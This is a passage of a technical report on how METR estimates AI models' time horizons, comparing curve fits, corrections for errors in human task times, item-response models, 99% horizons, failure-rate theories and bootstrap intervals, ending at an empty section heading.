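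Barry also tried a Weibull curve and a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model. Four other methods assumed no formula for the whole curve. They included a rolling average of the success rate over tasks within a factor of two in human time, and LOESS, which fits a series of local regressions.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Across recent models, the alternatives to METR's usual curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The usual curve's estimates are therefore near the high end for the 50% horizon and near the low end for the 80% horizon. Barry did not spend much time on each method and warns that some may contain mistakes.

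A logistic curve can also underestimate the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a critique by the LessWrong user shash42, points to METR's first result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, and these failures pulled down the curve for shorter tasks. By the post's count, the suite then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, about six of which were longer than two hours.

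A commenter on the post estimated the horizons with local regressions instead and found a similar growth trend but somewhat wider confidence intervals. In a logistic fit, results on ten-minute tasks affect the estimate of a 50% horizon several hours long, whereas a local regression uses only tasks with lengths near the horizon. Some of the precision of METR's estimates therefore comes from the assumption that one formula describes tasks of every length.

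*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the logistic curve with exponential decay in human time on mathematical programming problems outside METR's suite. The two curves ranked the AI models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats a fitted horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, and the horizon depends on the task family and the choice of human baseline. It does not treat the logistic formula as an explanation of how an AI model's reasoning fails.

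### Which curve predicts best

Barry compared the curves by cross-validation. For each AI model, he removed each family of tasks in turn, fitted each curve to the remaining families, and used it to predict the model's success on the removed tasks. He removed whole families because tasks in the same family can be so similar that results on one would reveal results on another.

The logistic curve with a common slope made the best predictions on both measures, squared error and likelihood. He also tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the stronger the pull, the better the predictions. A separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. The usual logistic curve, the curve with a reliability ceiling, the Weibull curve and LOESS all predicted about equally well, but less well than the common-slope curve.

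For Opus 4.6, this result favours a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes over METR's published 12 hours. Even a clear win in cross-validation is limited evidence for the shorter horizon, because the test averages over all AI models and all tasks, most of which are much shorter than eight hours. A curve could predict these tasks best and still be wrong about the task length at which a very strong model's success rate falls to 50%. Curves that score about equally in cross-validation can also give different horizons, because the measured tasks do not determine the curve's shape at long task lengths.

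### Errors in the human times

All the curves so far treat the human times as exact. Barry estimated the errors in these times from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks that had both an expert's estimate and measured times. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true human time, and about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the error, so the geometric mean of four successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true time in 80% of cases. Long tasks benefit least from averaging because few of them have measured times. METR reported in January 2026 that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

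These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task rated at 16 hours might really take 8 hours or 32. The suite contains many more tasks near 8 hours than near 32, so an overestimate is more likely. An AI model that succeeds at tasks with overestimated lengths then appears to have a longer time horizon than it should.

Errors in the rated times also flatten the curve, because tasks with the same rated time then have different true times, so success changes less from one rated time to the next. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, simulated this on 60,845 evaluations of AI models at labour-market tasks. They started with a slope of 1.08 and multiplied the task durations by random errors. The slope fell to 0.27, the value in their own data, only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausibly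 large. Barry's figures imply a median error of about a factor of 2 for METR's expert estimates, so errors of that size should flatten a curve much less.

Barry used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) to estimate what the horizons would be without the errors. He added more random error to the human times at several levels, creating 200 altered datasets for each level. He fitted the curve to each dataset and recorded how the horizon changed as the errors grew. He then extended this trend backwards, past the real data, to the point where the errors would be zero.

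He assumed that the horizon grows in proportion to exp(bλ), where λ is the amount of added error relative to the amount already in the data, and estimated b from the simulations. The corrected horizon is the value at λ = −1, which is the original horizon multiplied by exp(−b). For Opus 4.6 and METR's usual curve, this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a fall of 36%. That fall implies that adding as much error as the data already contained lengthened the horizon by 57% on average.

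The table gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 for four curves, before and after the correction. For every curve except the first, the uncorrected figure is calculated from the corrected one and the percentage change that Barry reported.

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min |
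| Logistic, common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min |

The correction reduces the ratio of the highest horizon to the lowest across the curves from 1.4 to 1.15. The common-slope curve hardly moves, probably because one model's errors near the edge of the suite cannot change a slope that all the models share.

The main weakness of SIMEX is that it extrapolates. Barry could observe what happens when errors grow, but he had to assume that the same trend holds when they shrink. He also had to assume how large the errors are and what distribution they follow. When he added as much error as he estimated the data already contained, the increase in the horizon ranged from 0% to 150% across simulations. For the leading models, he could not rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere between 0% and 60%. With LOESS, the method failed for the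 50% horizon because some of the altered datasets gave curves that never fell to 50%.

As a simpler check, Barry capped every human time at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. He concluded that large overestimates of a few long tasks do not explain the long horizons, though the cap cannot correct a two-hour task rated at six hours. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, errors in the human times made little difference to the 50% horizon.

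*Think Fast* (2026), a study of the tasks that AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, uses AI models to estimate how long tasks take humans where no measurements exist. It includes the errors in these estimates in its analysis instead of correcting for them afterwards. On the benchmarks with real human times, the estimates were off by a factor of about 1.7 on average. The researchers used 1,075 pairs of real and estimated times to fit a normal distribution for the logarithm of the real time given the estimated time, and carried that uncertainty through to the time horizons. The fitted distribution can account for very long estimates tending to be too long, if the pairs include enough long tasks.

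### Whose time counts as human time

METR's human times are affected not only by random errors but also by who does the tasks and which attempts METR counts. If people took twice as long on every task, the same AI results would give horizons twice as long, and the curve would fit equally well. Cross-validation therefore cannot detect an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor.

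METR's human completion times may be too short for the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half succeeded. People who would have needed longer tended to drop out, partly because METR's payment scheme rewarded giving up early. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the success curve to the human attempts, the 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered this figure artificially low.

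The human completion times may overstate how long the work takes someone who already knows it. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and maintainers of a METR code repository on the same software issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. AI models' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A 12-hour horizon on METR's scale therefore means 12 hours of work for a skilled newcomer to the project, which may take an insider one or two hours.

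Kwa and colleagues found a similar effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. The researchers timed contractors on four fixes rated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. For weak models, which mostly succeed at easy tasks, horizons based on the annotators' estimates were much shorter than those on METR's tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Errors that affect short and long tasks differently can change the apparent growth rate as well as the horizons.

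### A curve that bends in the same place for every AI model

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Item-response theory, the statistical approach behind many standardized tests, instead estimates each question's difficulty from the answers. Nguyen and Fithian used methods from item-response theory to test METR's assumption on its data for 26 AI models.

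They took the common-slope logistic curve as their baseline, since it had beaten METR's usual curve in Barry's test and did so again on all but one of their own measures. Their Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The ability α differs between AI models, but β and the function f are the same for all of them. Nguyen and Fithian built f from a spline, a set of smooth pieces joined end to end, and required that it never fall as human time increases. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian think METR's splines probably did no better than the common-slope curve because the shape of each was estimated from a single model's results.

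Model 2 also gives every task its own difficulty, which is f(log₂ t) plus a random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. The typical size of both random amounts can change with human time. The family term replaces METR's 1/√n weights. The researchers obtain a success curve by averaging the chance of success over the difficulties that a new task of a given human time might have.

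They compared the models by cross-validation, splitting the 79 families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They used four scores:

- the log score, which is the likelihood measure that METR's fit uses
- the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities
- a score for the 50% horizon alone
- a score for the 80% horizon alone

The two horizon scores penalize results on the wrong side of the estimated horizon. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for each failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. For a 50% horizon, both penalties are 0.5. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each of the four scores with three weightings, which gave 12 measures. The first weighted all tasks equally, the second weighted all task families equally, and the third used METR's compromise between the two.

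Both of their models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12. For most individual AI models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for the new curves depends on the pooled results.

The fitted function f is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute task. The horizons that changed most were those of six AI models, mostly from the GPT-4 period, that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the three curves nearly coincided.

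Nguyen and Fithian's baseline and both of their models use one slope for all AI models, so their agreement does not settle the horizon of Opus 4.6. Changing that assumption moved its estimate from 12 hours to 8 hours 20 minutes.

Where f is nearly flat, a slight rise in α moves the 50% point a long way along the time axis. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A small uncertainty about ability can also become a large uncertainty about the horizon, so an upper percentile for a horizon in this region would be high even if the evaluator knew the AI model's ability quite precisely.

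Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer tasks. Somewhere beyond 30 hours, the curve could be flat again or unusually steep. A forecaster who puts a 95th percentile at 100 hours is therefore making an assumption about the difficulty of tasks that METR has not yet built, and a good fit below 30 hours does little to support that assumption.

When rescaled to the units of METR's chart, the abilities from Model 2 matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be a better measure of general ability on the suite than of the task length, in human time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This makes little difference where f is straight, but between 2 and 30 minutes the published horizon can be far from the real 50% point.

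### The choice of tasks

Barry thinks that task selection adds more uncertainty than any choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, already include the uncertainty from task selection. Reasonable alternative curves generally gave horizons inside those intervals.

A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. METR has published the instructions and solutions of 34 of its 228 tasks, so an AI developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. In one analysis, removing these tasks changed the 50% horizons of most AI models by 5% to 10%, some upwards and some downwards, but reduced that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

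Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks, each with a human time of eight hours. On four of them, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of the four and in 86% at the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The tasks involve optimizing code or models, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at.

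Barry thinks the successes are probably genuine and attributes the difference to ordinary noise from a small number of tasks. METR could still reasonably have published the private-only horizon. Adding the SIMEX correction lowers that horizon further, to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes for the four curves in the table above. The choice of curve then changes the result by less than 10%, while dropping the public tasks has lowered it by about a quarter to a third.

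Kwa and colleagues found that such effects influence all AI models in much the same way, because a suite with easier tasks at a given length raises every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident about the growth trend than about any single horizon. The trend does not help an evaluator who needs to know whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold, such as 20 hours.

The uncertainty is larger still when the evaluator cares about a different type of work. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) reports that when METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, the horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. The horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the AI models perceived images poorly. METR's confidence intervals do not cover differences of this size, because the bootstrap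 only resamples tasks already in the suite.

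## Time horizons at 80% success and above

Estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon differ by at most a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable curves, and estimates of its 80% horizon by at most a factor of about 2. At 99% success, curves that fit the test results about equally well can differ by a factor of ten or more. METR publishes no 99% horizons, but success rates above 80% matter for delegating work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures are costly or hard to spot.

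### Extending the curve to 99%

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the note by Alexander Barry discussed above, estimates Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 76 minutes after correcting for errors in the human times. The correction adds 9%, so the uncorrected estimate is about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon is 719 minutes.

A log-logistic curve through both points has a slope of ln 4 / ln(719/70), or 0.595. Its 99% horizon is

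719 × (1/99)^(1/0.595) = 0.32 minutes, or 19 seconds

A Weibull curve gives a success rate of exp(−(t/s)^k) at human time t, where s is the scale and k is the shape. Fitting it to the same two points gives k = 0.487 and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simpler curve with one parameter. The curve assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, so its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and it determines every other horizon. For Opus 4.6, this curve gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, more than three times the 70 minutes from METR's curve, and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

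| Success level | Log-logistic | Weibull | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 hours | 140 hours | 40 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 1 minute |

The log-logistic and Weibull columns agree at 50% and 80% because both curves pass through those points. They differ by a factor of 2.7 at 99% and 3.4 at 10%, and the 10% horizon matters more to an evaluator worried about misuse. The 99.9% figures are shorter than the shortest tasks in METR's suite, which take a person about a second. Taken literally, they mean that Opus 4.6 fails more than one attempt in a thousand at every real task.

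In METR's formula, the natural logarithm of the horizon at a given success level is ln h − L/β, where h is the 50% horizon, β is the slope and L is the log-odds of that success level. L is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. An error in the slope alone therefore does not change the 50% horizon, but it changes the logarithm of the 99% horizon 3.3 times as much as that of the 80% horizon. If the slope for Opus 4.6 were 0.70 instead of 0.595, its 80% horizon would rise from 70 to 99 minutes and its 99% horizon from 19 seconds to about a minute.

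Slopes are uncertain by at least that much. The common-slope curve, which made the best predictions in Barry's cross-validation, implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes for Opus 4.6, six times the figure from METR's usual curve. The slope also depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. When Barry counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve, the 99% horizon was at least 3.7 minutes.

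Fitting a separate slope to each AI model can reverse the ranking of two models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the log-logistic curve to METR's public results and found a 50% horizon of 218 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro and 664 minutes for Opus 4.6. With the slopes from the same fits, Opus 4.6 still leads at 80%, with 68 minutes to Gemini 3 Pro's 55, but at 99% its horizon is 20 seconds and Gemini 3 Pro's is 2.3 minutes. The fitted slope for Opus 4.6 is probably too flat. Cross-validation favoured a common slope, which gives the same ranking at every success level.

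The 80% horizon has a milder form of the same problem. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. An AI model that improves on long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. METR described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

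METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Its current suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. The estimate is close to the 299 consecutive successes needed to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks would have to be broken or wrongly scored, because if 2% were, even a perfect system would level off at 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR finds it hard to design such tasks and to time people on them reliably. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed similar trends. Even if that is right, the growth rate does not determine the level of the 99% horizon.

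### Typical and marginal horizons

The phrase "80% horizon" can mean two things when tasks of the same length, measured by the time a human needs to complete them, differ in difficulty. The typical horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

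Suppose a system's success rates on five one-hour tasks are 99%, 97%, 90%, 40% and 5%. The median is 90%, but the average is 66%. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones can raise it, because a success rate of 90% can rise by at most 10 points. A success rate of 50% can rise as far as it can fall, so at that level the typical and marginal horizons are the same if the difficulties are spread symmetrically.

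In February 2026 Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data with a Bayesian item-response model, in which a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human time but also varies randomly between tasks. Moss estimated that one standard deviation of this random variation is equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in length, so a one-hour task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI models as an average task of 4.7 hours. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss found a typical 80% horizon, which assumes average difficulty for a task's length, of 21.1 minutes, and a marginal one, which accounts for the random variation, of 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because a user does not know in advance whether a task is unusually hard.

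The 4.7-fold spread cannot by itself explain why Moss's two figures differ by a factor of 26. The gap it produces is largest for a system that always completes tasks below some difficulty and never completes harder ones. Such a system has the same typical horizon at every success level. One task in five is at least 0.84 standard deviations harder than average, equivalent to a 3.7-fold change in length, so the system's marginal 80% horizon is its typical horizon divided by 3.7. The model also gives each task its own slope, and tasks on which strong and weak AI models do almost equally well would lower the average success rate further. This may account for much of the remaining gap.

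Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, hard or easy, and never estimates the average difficulty, which a typical horizon would require. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not typical horizons but doubted that they were marginal ones, because METR does not explicitly average over task difficulties. Barry answered that a model without a separate difficulty term absorbs the spread in difficulty into the slope of its curve. Barry and Kwa seem right on this point, although the logistic curve can only approximate the result. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon, at any success level, from the average success rate over tasks of a given length.

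Kwa could not explain why Moss's marginal horizons were so low. For the newest AI model on Moss's chart, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the marginal horizon was 5 minutes and the typical horizon was 110 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Barry suggested that Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in task difficulty. Many of METR's human times are experts' estimates, and if an expert wrongly estimates that a task takes one hour, the task looks unusually hard or easy for its length. Barry's own Bayesian model treated measured and estimated times separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. Its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. He thought part of the increase came from how the model selected its data, and most of the differences were within the uncertainty of the estimates.

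Moss and Barry fitted careful Bayesian models to nearly the same data, but Moss's marginal 80% horizons were far below METR's and Barry's were above them. Part of the difference arises because the estimates apply to different situations. Barry's apply to someone who knows the measured time a person takes to do the task. Moss's are closer to the situation of a manager who has only a rough guess of that time, and so faces both the spread in difficulty and the error in the guess. The distinction will matter more as tasks get longer, because few of the longest tasks in METR's suite have measured times.

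Barry's later note for METR found a smaller effect from errors in rated task length alone. These errors tend to lower 80% horizons, which are more sensitive to long tasks rated as too short than to short tasks rated as too long. He thought the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

### Constant and changing failure rates

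A theory of why AI agents fail could help to choose between the curves where the data don't distinguish them. Ord's constant rate follows from a simple theory in which a task is a long chain of steps and the agent must get every step right. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so an agent with a one-day horizon doesn't gain a two-day horizon by splitting the work into two one-day parts.

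If success rates follow an exponential curve, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He fitted exponential curves to six AI models and judged that these curves matched METR's results about as well overall as the log-logistic curve, which has one more parameter. Under the exponential curve, each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a log-logistic curve that has Opus 4.6's slope, the delay would be six and a half years.

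People's results did not fit the theory that the failure rate stays constant over the length of a task. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate therefore predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that a group of people with different constant failure rates would produce the same pattern.

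Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate is constant by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a value below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. The shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton read this as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, though less well than people do.

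This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave less weight to the better fit, which a second parameter always brings, than to the Weibull shape parameter being below 1 for every model. However, the Weibull curve did not beat METR's log-logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted better for seven AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic.

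Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure. The gap for Opus 4.6 in the table above is only a factor of 2.7 because both curves pass through the same 80% point. When each curve is instead fitted to all the results, the two can already disagree at 80%, and the disagreement grows at higher success rates. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

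METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, no better than older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape of 0.48, fairly close to the human value, so Ord expected the fitted shape to be lower than for other AI models and was puzzled to find it about the same. METR's fitting procedure may partly explain this, because it still had the regularization mistake that flattened its curves. Zhao fitted the same release of METR's data with effectively no regularization penalty and slightly different rules for including runs, and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a slope of almost exactly 1, which puts the 80% horizon at 33 minutes. The published gap between the two horizons came mostly from the high 50% figure.

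### Why the curve cannot show a falling rate

The success curve averages over many tasks, so its failure rate can fall with task length even if each task's failure rate is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 73% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would then complete 28% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 45%. The average failure rate falls because the agent's successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easier half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and demographers have known the effect for decades from studies of mortality.

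Zhao worked out how far differences in task difficulty undermine the argument from Weibull fits. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, and failures within each task follow a Weibull distribution with a shape k that is the same for all tasks. An average success curve that is log-logistic with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β, and one that is Weibull with shape κ is compatible with any k of at least κ. Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 for an AI model therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising. As a check, Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates and different difficulties, and a Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53.

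A log-logistic curve has a slope of 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Above that ratio, Zhao's model requires a rising rate. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about a tenth, so its curve doesn't show whether the rate rises or falls.

The result also weakens Ord's reason for preferring the Weibull curve at 99%. Both families can arise from the same behaviour within tasks, such as steps with constant failure rates, if task difficulty varies in the right way. Choosing between 7 and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6 therefore means choosing between two distributions of task difficulty, with no theory of how difficulty is distributed.

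### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task can separate differences between tasks from changes in the risk of failure during a task. If a task has success probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². In Zhao's model, squaring p is equivalent to doubling the task's accumulated risk of failure, or, with shape parameter k, to making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. The curve for two successes in a row is therefore the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings of human time toward shorter tasks.

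The example with two half-lives has a constant failure rate (k = 1). Two runs at a random one-hour task both succeed 58% of the time, the same as one run at a random two-hour task, so the shift is one doubling of task length. The shift is larger if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, smaller if the rate rises, and zero if an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others.

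Zhao estimated the shift using METR's older release of 170 tasks and its newer release of 228. The two share 155 tasks, so they are not independent checks. No AI model in the main analyses had a 95% interval entirely above one doubling, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 0.53 doublings (interval 0.29 to 0.93), so completing a task twice in a row was about as hard for the model as completing a task 1.45 times as long once.

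A shift below one doubling suggests a rising rate. Zhao focused on models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, and the intervals were entirely below one doubling for nine of the ten in the newer release and all five in the older one. Another analysis that Zhao cites, of how often four runs all succeed, implies average shifts of 0.61 and 0.63 doublings in the two releases, but it used the same runs.

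The evidence for a rising rate is weaker than those counts suggest, because it depends on runs at the same task being independent apart from the task's difficulty. If runs launched together share a fault in the testing setup, they will agree more often and the shift will look too small. Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five models in the older release still had intervals below one doubling. In the newer release, only five models had enough such pairs, and three of them had intervals below one doubling. Opus 4.6 was not among the three, because its interval now reached 1.05. A direct test found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but in simulations it detected a real correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Raising any of these models' estimates to one doubling would take a much larger correlation, of at least 0.26.

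The answer also depends on where the human times come from. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured times in the newer release, none of the ten strongest models had an interval below one. The median estimate across all eligible models was 0.66 doublings on the full set, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only, and Zhao could not explain the differences. Random errors in the times usually make the shift look larger, so they would tend to hide a rising rate rather than create one. Zhao also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length and that the average curve is log-logistic. The data cannot confirm either assumption. Zhao did not correct the intervals for the number of models tested. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results.

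Even a firm estimate of k above 1 could be explained in two ways. Errors might compound, making an agent more likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Or the risk of failure on a whole task might grow faster than the time a person needs for it, without the agent becoming more likely to fail as it works. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because METR never tests an agent on the same task at different lengths. Zhao proposes doing so by running agents repeatedly on tasks cut off at several points, and also inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

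## When a measurement gives only a floor

A test score can show that an AI model has at least a certain level of capability without putting an upper bound on it. The test may have too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail, or the testers may not have got the model's best performance. METR's suite had too few hard tasks for the strongest models of 2026, and METR warned in May that the suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

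### How METR builds its interval

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the original 79, with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family in the same way, and attempts within each task. Next it recalculates the family weights, fits a new success curve and records the 50% horizon. After many rounds, it takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded horizons as the ends of the interval.

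METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model, so each model's interval includes the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen. Because the models share those tasks, their intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better. To compare two models, an evaluator can draw the same task families for both in each bootstrap round and record the ratio of their horizons, which cancels out much of the shared uncertainty.

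The bootstrap treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included their uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. That increase reflects only random errors. If the people METR timed were all faster than typical, or all slower, by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, relied on AI for nearly all the code.

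### Why the upper end runs away

The bootstrap resamples only the tasks in METR's suite, none of which is longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the upper end of its confidence interval depends on a few failures.

Suppose all of a model's failures on long tasks come from three of the 79 families. A resample has a (76/79)⁷⁹, or 4.7%, chance of containing none of the three. A 95% interval cuts off only the highest 2.5% of horizons, so its upper end would come from a resample in which the model never fails a long task. With four such families, only 1.6% of resamples would contain none of them, and the upper end would come from a resample with at least one long-task failure.

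When a model fails few long tasks, the fitted curve is almost flat, so a small change in its slope greatly changes the 50% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, and METR's logistic curve passes through that point and another at eight hours. The slope β is the difference between the log-odds of success at the two points, divided by ln 8. The 50% horizon in hours is exp(2.197/β), where 2.197 is the log-odds of 90%.

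| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13 hours |
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |
| 85% | 19,500 hours |

METR's suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. If repeated runs of a task mostly agree, the standard error of a 70% success rate on 31 tasks is about eight percentage points, so the evaluator could not confidently tell 70% from 80%, even though the horizons for those two rates differ by a factor of nine.

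The lower end of the interval is more stable because it comes from resamples with many failures, where the curve crosses 50% at a length the suite covers. As a result, the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

Adding long tasks narrows the range. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to build, and models improve in the meantime. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI developed a set of longer programming tasks called MirrorCode, which models had partly saturated before it was finished.

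Evaluators can also add hypothetical tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how well OpenAI's model does when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. The available short-answer tasks gave a 50% horizon of 150 minutes, but they included too few long ones to determine the right side of the curve. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would score zero on all of them, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour.

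The new interval is fairly narrow and excludes the original estimate, even though the analysts observed nothing new. It reflects the uncertainty in the real results but treats the invented failures as certain. Assuming failure may be reasonable for a model that has to answer at once. But for a model working normally on software tasks, assuming failure above 30 hours would presuppose what an upper-tail estimate is meant to measure.

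### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

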